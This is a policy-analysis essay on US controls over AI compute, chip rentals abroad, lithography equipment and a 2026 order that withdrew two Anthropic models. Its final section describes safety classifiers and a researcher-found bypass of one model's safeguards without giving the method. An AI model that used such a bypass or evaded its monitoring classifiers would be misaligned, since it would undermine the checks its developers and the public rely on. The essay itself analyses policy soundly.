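Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Business Times. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*.

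If the interval between Moonshot's models doubled, its next model would arrive about six months late and the one after it a year late. US senators recently cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. A six-month delay for every leading Chinese developer would therefore be a large effect for an export control.

Moonshot's forecast assumes that it will lose all its rented compute, but the rule lets it rent up to the limit and lets providers apply for licences to exceed that. Moonshot might also find more compute inside China. It has good reason to plan for the worst, and the rule is too new for anyone to have checked the forecast against what happens.

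Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One of the people cited in the Reuters report said the new rule could delay the release until 2027, but the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, better engineering can make up for some of the lost compute.

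Rental prices have fallen, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. The Business Times cites an index on which an hour on a B300 cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 about four weeks later. Prices of computing power tend to fall anyway, so this 7% drop is weak evidence by itself that those customers are leaving.

### The Megaspeed case

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how much investigations of rented chips depend on the host country. Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, also operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor.

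These allegations differ in law, because smuggling chips into China was already illegal, whereas running chips in Johor for a Chinese customer may have been lawful until November 2026. An inspector who counted every chip in the data centre could rule out smuggling without learning whether Alibaba was using the chips.

The US investigation of Megaspeed moved slowly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local officers. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether anyone halted the Commerce Department's inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators.

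BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, on November 24, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls about 13-fold in 17 months. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed limited the damage, but it did not disable the chips the company already had.

The listing also appears to contain a mistake. BIS put three of the companies under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry replied that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, is not a Malaysian entity and does not operate in a Malaysian data centre. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary. Even after two years of investigation, US officials would have benefited from a better view of their partners' company registers.

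### How host countries differ

Singapore has done the most visible police work. Its officers took part in the Megaspeed inspection, and its authorities are still investigating the company and have arrested people in a separate server case. Singapore has had a law controlling trade in strategic goods since the early 2000s. Its small territory, well-run port and reliable company register help investigators find out who bought what.

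Malaysia passed a similar law in 2010. In July 2025 it began requiring anyone who exports American AI chips or moves them through the country to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. Its response to the Megaspeed listing was softer. According to Tan, the government is advising data centres not to house, rent space to or serve the seven companies. Officials had previously visited data centres that Speedmatrix used, and the ministry described these visits as routine monitoring.

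Permits can make it harder to ship chips out of Malaysia secretly, but they do not resolve every case. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), a server rack sent to Malaysia as a licensed sample in late 2025 later turned up in Shanghai, and nobody has confirmed how it got there. Requiring permits to move chips also does little when the chips stay in place and a customer abroad uses them remotely.

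Many countries have much less capacity to enforce controls. The UN Security Council tried to set a minimum standard in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. States must have effective border controls, license exports of related materials, control goods in transit and check who the end users will be. The resolution acknowledges that some governments lack the laws, experience or money to do this, and it invites other states to help. A committee collects national reports but cannot punish a state that passes a law and never enforces it.

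The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington tries to measure the difference with its Peddling Peril Index. The index ranks about 200 countries and territories on their international commitments, laws, ability to detect sensitive trade, controls on financing and quality of enforcement. Enforcement counts for more than legislation, because a country can copy another's export law in a few months but needs years to train customs officers and prosecutors. Among the five countries in the BIS rule, Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive law on strategic trade, and Thailand passed one in 2019 but has been slow to implement it.

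Neither the resolution nor the index was designed for rented compute. A country could have excellent customs officers but no official who has ever asked a data centre for a list of its customers. Controls on financing may be a better guide to how well a country could oversee rented compute. Banks already have to find out who owns a company before they move its money, and a government that can supervise those checks has some of the skills it would need to supervise a cloud company.

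A capable government also needs a legal duty to act. Norway and Britain both have capable governments, but ByteDance still got its chips through Nscale. No rule at the time clearly forbade it. Even now, the duty comes from American law, which Norwegian officials have no general obligation to enforce.

### Checking cloud customers

The BIS rule makes suppliers and data centres responsible for knowing their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. An operator can trace a company's ownership from its registration papers to its ultimate parent. For Nscale's customer, this would lead from Spring in Singapore to ByteDance in China. The operator can then check whether payments, network addresses and the people giving technical instructions match what the customer has said about itself.

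BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), already requires exporters to give the agency a list of certain remote users, including those in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The November rule extends customer checks to data centres around the world.

Paperwork is least effective against customers who resell access. A Singapore company with genuine local owners could rent 1,000 H100s and pass the access on to a developer in Shanghai. Ten apparently unrelated companies could also rent 100 each for the same hidden user. To catch either arrangement, the operator has to compare accounts and monitor how customers use the chips. Training a large model tends to keep hundreds of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, which the operator can see without reading the customer's files.

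Location checks do not solve the problem either, because they show where a chip is, not where its user is. Nvidia plans to require them for cloud companies outside the United States, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Central Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart, so the checks may not show which country a chip is in.

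Checking the identity of large customers should cost little compared with what they pay. Renting 200 B300s continuously for a year at $7.19 an hour each costs about $12.6 million. Investigating the customer's owners for $50,000, an invented but fairly generous figure, would add 0.4% to the bill. The threshold lets operators concentrate on a few big accounts. Applying the same checks to every student who rents one chip would cost far more in proportion and raise stronger objections about privacy.

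Lost business probably costs operators more than the checks themselves. Legitimate customers may not want to reveal their investors or what they are training, and can move to a provider that asks fewer questions. An operator that checks carefully may also find that it needs a licence to serve its largest customer. Nscale's largest customer brought in almost three quarters of its revenue in one year.

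### Investment or enforcement

Governments, like operators, are tempted to inspect loosely, and they have more money at stake. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Strict inspection could drive some of that money to a neighbouring country, while most of the security benefit would go to the United States.

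Malaysia also has reasons not to choose between the United States and China. Mustaffa reports that American companies were its largest foreign investors in the period, with about RM60 billion, but Chinese companies invested about RM38 billion. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project said that up to half of the contracted future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built because of the new rule.

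To discourage countries from tolerating evasion of US export controls, BIS threatens them with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in its export system. The threat is serious for Malaysia, whose data centres depend on American chips, and its government has responded quickly. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports the government's public position.

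The exemption for American companies gives host countries a more attractive reason to cooperate, because a data centre that loses Chinese customers can look for American ones, as some in Asia are already doing. But the exemption also favours American cloud companies over local ones, which may displease a government that hoped to build its own industry. The Chinese government has called the rule "economic coercion".

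Threats work less well on countries that have little to lose. A state with few data centres and weak customs enforcement might gain a great deal from one large Chinese customer, and would not miss American chips it never expected to receive. The Commerce Department can add such a country to the list of five, but it first has to notice that the chips have arrived. BIS has so few officials stationed abroad that it will often depend on the host government for that information.

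## Chipmaking equipment and the need for allied agreement

China could escape the limits on buying and renting American chips by making enough good chips of its own. To do that, it needs machines that only a few companies can build, and the most important of these is Dutch. The United States can act alone to stop Nvidia from selling a chip, but it needs help from the Netherlands and Japan to keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

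### How the machines print a chip

A chip factory prints circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. A photolithography machine does this by projecting a pattern onto the wafer with light. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure depends mainly on the wavelength of the light:

$$\text{smallest feature}\approx k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and put water in front of the lens, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.35, they can print features of about 50 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print features of about 14 nanometres, even with an NA of 0.33.

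A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by printing each layer in several passes, which engineers call multipatterning. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) write in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that this works down to the 7-nanometre generation of chips. (The names of chip generations no longer match any measurement on the chip.) Every extra pass takes time and can ruin the chip if it is slightly misaligned.

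EUV light is very hard to make and to steer. In machines made by the Dutch company ASML, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only the German company Zeiss can make some of these mirrors. If one were enlarged to the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.

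ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use them for commercial production until 2019. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV during that time. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers. Low and his coauthors put ASML's share of the market for immersion DUV machines at 98.7%.

Chipmaking machines are a more lasting source of leverage than chips. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) points out that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so smugglers have to keep bringing in new ones. Barnett notes that the small number of suppliers would also make it easier to track new chips under a treaty.

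### How three governments aligned

In 2019 the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. EUV machines already required an export licence, so the government could block the sale without a new law by declining to renew the licence. No EUV machine has legally gone to China since.

Immersion DUV machines were more difficult to control. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of American equipment to China's advanced chip factories before its allies Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to do the same. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. In 2024 the Dutch extended the requirement to two older models.

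China bought chipmaking equipment before the rules took effect. It imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese factories stockpiled before the restrictions.

The agreement also had two large gaps. Some Chinese factories can still buy one immersion lithography machine, the NXT:1980Di, because the rules depend partly on which factory is buying. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that both allies also let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even when the companies could no longer sell those machines there. Lithography machines need spare parts and skilled engineers to keep running. A government that banned servicing could therefore gradually reduce the output of machines it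 had already let out of the country, which it cannot do with a downloaded AI model.

US export controls bar American companies from selling to or servicing many of the chip factories that their foreign competitors still supply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* calls this a structural flaw, because a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American tool can often buy a Dutch or Japanese one.

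### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act to close these gaps. The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and ask allied governments to deny licences for servicing at listed factories (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, on the grounds that they use American technology. This threat has some force against ASML because it makes EUV light sources in San Diego.

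Lawmakers later narrowed the bill but kept the countrywide ban on immersion DUV (Reuters, *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*). Supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) adds that he thought the bill's passage was still uncertain but was preparing for it. If it passes, his government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

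The Dutch have a lot of money at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. That would be roughly €9 billion a year if sales continued at the pace of the third quarter, when they totaled €11.7 billion.

### Why the existing body could not do it

The three governments already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Its 42 members keep a common list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The list covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, with feature size calculated from the formula above using a k of 0.35. EUV machines are well within that limit, but immersion DUV machines are just outside it, at 50 nanometres.

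Changing the Wassenaar control list requires every member's agreement, including Russia's. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, there was little hope that it would help the United States and its allies tighten controls on advanced technology. Even when members agree on an item, each government decides for itself whether to license a particular sale. CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded Wassenaar, was much stricter because any member could veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

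CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* goes further and says that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. But both governments did so in their 2023 rules. EU law, for example, lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The paper is more convincing when it says that such controls take a lot of time and domestic political support.

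The EU has a common control list, but its member states issue the licences and enforce the rules, so the European Commission cannot promise the United States that ASML will stop selling a machine. The Dutch government has to make that decision and face Chinese retaliation for it, although the rest of the EU would share any benefit.

A smaller group of countries could negotiate its own agreement, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023, but the United States may now be less able to negotiate one. According to CSIS, BIS has cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, and officials who negotiated earlier deals have left.

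### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose three allies each have a company selling chipmaking machines to China. Each time an ally stops these sales, it loses €3 billion a year, and all three allies become safer, which each values at €2 billion a year. The numbers are invented. The table shows the yearly result for one ally, in billions of euros.

| | Both other allies restrict sales | Neither other ally does |
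|---|---|---|
| **This ally restricts sales** | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **This ally keeps selling** | 4 | 0 |

If all three allies restrict sales, each is €3 billion better off than if none does. But whatever the others do, an ally gains €1 billion by continuing to sell. Economists call this a free-rider problem. If each government considers only its own interests, none will restrict sales, even though all of them would prefer that everyone did.

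The United States can change the result by penalizing an ally more than €1 billion for continuing to sell, which is roughly what the MATCH Act tries to do, or by compensating the ally for its lost sales. If Chinese retaliation costs each restricting ally another €2 billion, the penalty or payment has to exceed €3 billion. Joint action still leaves each ally €1 billion ahead at that level of retaliation, but if retaliation costs more than €3 billion, the allies are better off doing nothing.

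Real allies differ more than those in the example. The United States probably cares more than the Netherlands about China's computing power, while most of the lost lithography sales would be Dutch. The need for agreement also depends on whether other companies sell substitutes. No other company can supply an EUV machine, so the Dutch government could block sales of them on its own. But several American and Japanese companies make tools for etching wafers. If only one country restricts its sales, companies elsewhere may take the business, and the country that acted first would lose sales and gain almost no security.

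The MATCH Act could also have effects that none of these governments intends. The Chinese memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting off their access would worsen a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand from AI data centres.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China showed in 2025 that it could do serious economic harm to countries that impose export controls. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Carmakers need the magnets for electric motors, and some car factories had to stop work within weeks.

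The United States made concessions that summer. It lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China and let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

The two countries went through this again in the autumn. In late September, BIS extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On October 9, China announced far broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. Three weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with its ownership rule. China's April controls stayed in place. The truce also covered tariffs and farm goods, so rare earths may not fully explain the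 deal, but the United States had bargained over an export control within weeks of issuing it.

Chinese retaliation can also hurt American allies. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and other products. CSIS attributes the takeover partly to American pressure connected with the ownership rule. China retaliated by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, and the shortage shut down Honda facilities in Mexico. The Dutch government therefore has good reason to consider the risk of retaliation when deciding whether to stop ASML's engineers from visiting Chinese factories.

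### How close China is to its own machines

Chinese engineers have built an EUV prototype, but nobody has reported that it can make a chip. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen finished the machine in early 2025 and that it produces EUV light. Former ASML engineers reportedly built it. The official target is to make chips with EUV by 2028, although Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees* cites experts who think 2030 is more likely.

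In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90% of the components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts, nearly 17 times as much, before they were fast enough for commercial factories. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One suggested that the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

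China has made more progress with DUV. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a state-backed company in Shanghai will make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo told Liu that delivering such a machine is much easier than keeping it running day and night for a year.

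Low and his coauthors used ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use. Their starting estimates are the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. These rest on essentially one company, and China has advantages that ASML lacked, such as knowing which approach works. The Shanghai machines may be early evidence that the DUV estimate is too late. But a prototype is weak evidence of when commercial production will begin, because ASML took 13 years to go from one to the other.

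Tighter controls might speed up China's development of its own chipmaking machines. ASML's finance chief says the MATCH Act would do so (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*), but ASML would probably oppose the act anyway because it would lose sales. China is already pursuing this without the act. In December 2025 it told chip factories to get at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, though CSIS reports that China has given Samsung and SK Hynix, which have factories there, one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. CSIS estimates that China produces about 1% of the lithography equipment it needs.

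### Years or months

The EUV ban has probably delayed China's chipmaking by years. In 2019, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was about four years behind Taiwan's TSMC. In mid-2026, China's most advanced production was still at 7 nanometres, which TSMC had reached in 2018, so the gap had grown to about eight years. China is now approaching the 5-nanometre generation with older machines. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this results in larger chips, more defects and longer production times. Even if China reaches 5 nanometres soon, it will be about six years behind TSMC. SMIC might have fallen further behind without the ban, but a company that could buy EUV machines would be very unlikely to make 5-nanometre chips without them.

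The DUV controls have achieved much less. China stockpiled machines before the controls began and can still buy some models, and ASML's engineers still maintain many of the machines it has. *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML's sales to China more than doubled in a single quarter of 2026. The controls may have slowed the growth of China's most advanced factories by months, but a delay of years seems implausible.

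A delay of years in chipmaking can delay a given AI capability by only months. Suppose that Chinese chips cost three times as much as foreign chips for the same computing power. If the cost of the capability falls sixfold a year, a developer that has to use Chinese chips gets it about seven months later than one that can use foreign chips. The delay would be longer if China could not make enough chips at any price, and shorter if the developer could smuggle foreign chips or rent them abroad.

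## The US order that withdrew two Anthropic models

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines usually take months or years to have much effect. But on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single evening. It could do so because one American company, Anthropic, controlled all access to them. The department lifted its order 18 days later, once Anthropic had strengthened a safeguard and promised to cooperate more closely with the government.

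### A voluntary review

Anthropic voluntarily limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through its Project Glasswing programme. Another developer with an equally capable model could have released it to everyone.

The White House then drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release. President Trump called off a signing event on May 21. He told journalists that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. The draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed at most 30 days.

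Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and helps the government choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. That part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

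Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though many news reports described it as a review before public release. The order does not define these partners or limit how long they may have the model to themselves, so a powerful model could stay with a small group indefinitely. In JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), Representative Don Beyer raises the opposite worry, criticising the order for still letting companies release powerful models.

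### How a developer controls access

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can decide who uses the model and for what, and can change those decisions later. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was available to the public.

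Giving the riskier version to approved users first, a form of staged release, lets defenders find and repair flaws before everyone else gets the same tool. A developer can investigate a limited number of organisations in some depth, but it knows far less about the public. An email address and a payment card are enough to bill someone, and a network address suggests which country they are in, but none of these proves their identity or citizenship.

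Identity checks are even harder when the customer is a business. A sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The developer sees the business's account but may know nothing about the employee or client behind a request. The business would have to check those people itself.

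The developer of a public model therefore relies more on monitoring what people ask for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers during use. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless. As an invented example, suppose that users send 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Any filter for something rare has this problem. The problem is especially difficult in cybersecurity, where someone repairing a program and someone attacking it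 often ask the same questions.

The developer also has to look for attacks that the classifiers miss. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days so that its staff can investigate misuse. It concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this has "real costs for us with customers". If the staff find a serious problem, they can ban a user, retrain a classifier or withdraw the model.

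### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, three days after the launch. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the government's AI rules.

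US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Companies that make aircraft parts or chips are familiar with the concept, and they can keep a few foreign engineers out of a laboratory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

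Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not keep serving Americans without also serving foreigners. The company says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available.

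The department's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the method allowed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would use the method, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

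Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to take Fable 5 away from Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the aim, restricting the model to Americans would not have been enough.

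That would also explain why the order matched the danger poorly. Export law gave the department power over foreigners' access, so the department had to restrict access by nationality. The order would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian employee of Anthropic from helping to repair its safeguards.

### A return in stages

On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's classifiers, but the government has not published the list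 or explained how it chose the institutions.

OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it to wait. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

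The Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. According to The Next Web, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and fix security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. He also wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

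Anthropic says that, under the arrangement, it will give the government early access to models that advance national security capabilities and to their safeguards. It will also report significant bypasses quickly, provide computing power for government testing and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming.

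Access to Mythos 5 remained limited after the order ended. The department no longer required a licence, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### What the withdrawal achieved

The order was far faster than the blacklisting of the cloud company Megaspeed, which took BIS well over a year. To withdraw Fable 5, BIS needed only one company to cooperate, and that company was American, easy to find and willing to obey.

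It is much less clear that the order prevented any harm. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts it. Officials might reasonably have worried that other bypasses would follow, and Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a way to defeat a model's safeguards broadly.

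If the aim was to give defenders time, 18 days was short, because software maintainers had patched very few of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found even after a month. The government may have been able to protect its own most important systems faster. Even a permanent withdrawal could have given defenders only limited extra time, because open-weight models tend to catch up on hacking tasks within months.

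Some of the harm fell on people outside the United States, who had no say in the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allies, and British testers lost access along with everyone else. Mythos 5 returned on June 26 to American institutions first, although hospitals and banks in allied countries use much of the same software and face the same attackers.

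The order also gave foreign customers a reason to doubt that they could rely on American models. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is providing Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. After June, a company like that has to plan for suddenly losing its best model. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, which Reddy wrote from India, discusses the US system as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country can control the AI it depends on. Switching to a Chinese supplier would not necessarily remove the risk, because China has its own controls on AI exports.

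In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The order barred any foreign nationals among them from using the model whose safeguards they were meant to improve.

### Arguments for and against the order

The government's case is that officials should withdraw a model first and examine the evidence afterwards, because waiting risks more harm than a needless withdrawal. Customers can wait a few weeks for a model, but a hospital cannot undo a successful attack on its systems. When officials first hear about a bypass, they do not know how far it extends, and attackers may learn of it while the developer is still investigating. The argument is persuasive for a short emergency, but officials could use it against almost any capable model, since none has perfect safeguards.

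Anthropic similarly objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no leading developer could release anything new. It did not deny that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for all leading developers. Such a process would have protected Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company had just lost its newest product while its competitors kept theirs.

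Other critics say that the government now requires licences in practice while denying it on paper. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June 2 order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and cites both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion and adds that OpenAI agreed to limit its own release two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government's request to OpenAI would have been hard to refuse, because the government had just shown that it could follow up with an order.

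The legal objection to a mandatory permit scheme is that no statute clearly authorises one. Just Security argued four days before the order against Anthropic that courts would quickly stop a scheme that lacked this authority. BIS has statutory power over exports, which gave the June 12 order a firmer basis than the voluntary review. It is still uncertain whether that power covers the use of a model on an American company's servers, because the department lifted the order before a court could decide.

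Some critics suspect the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, as the Brennan Center recounts. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the order against Fable 5.

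The treatment of GPT-5.6 gives their denial some support, because the government also held back OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a public order after its own. If an official's account to Axios is accurate, the most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic had refused to pause voluntarily. That would make personal hostility less necessary as an explanation, but it would strengthen the charge that the review is voluntary only for companies that agree.

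Even if officials acted in good faith in June, they could later abuse their power to decide in secret. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but under the present arrangements the public would have no reliable way to find out.

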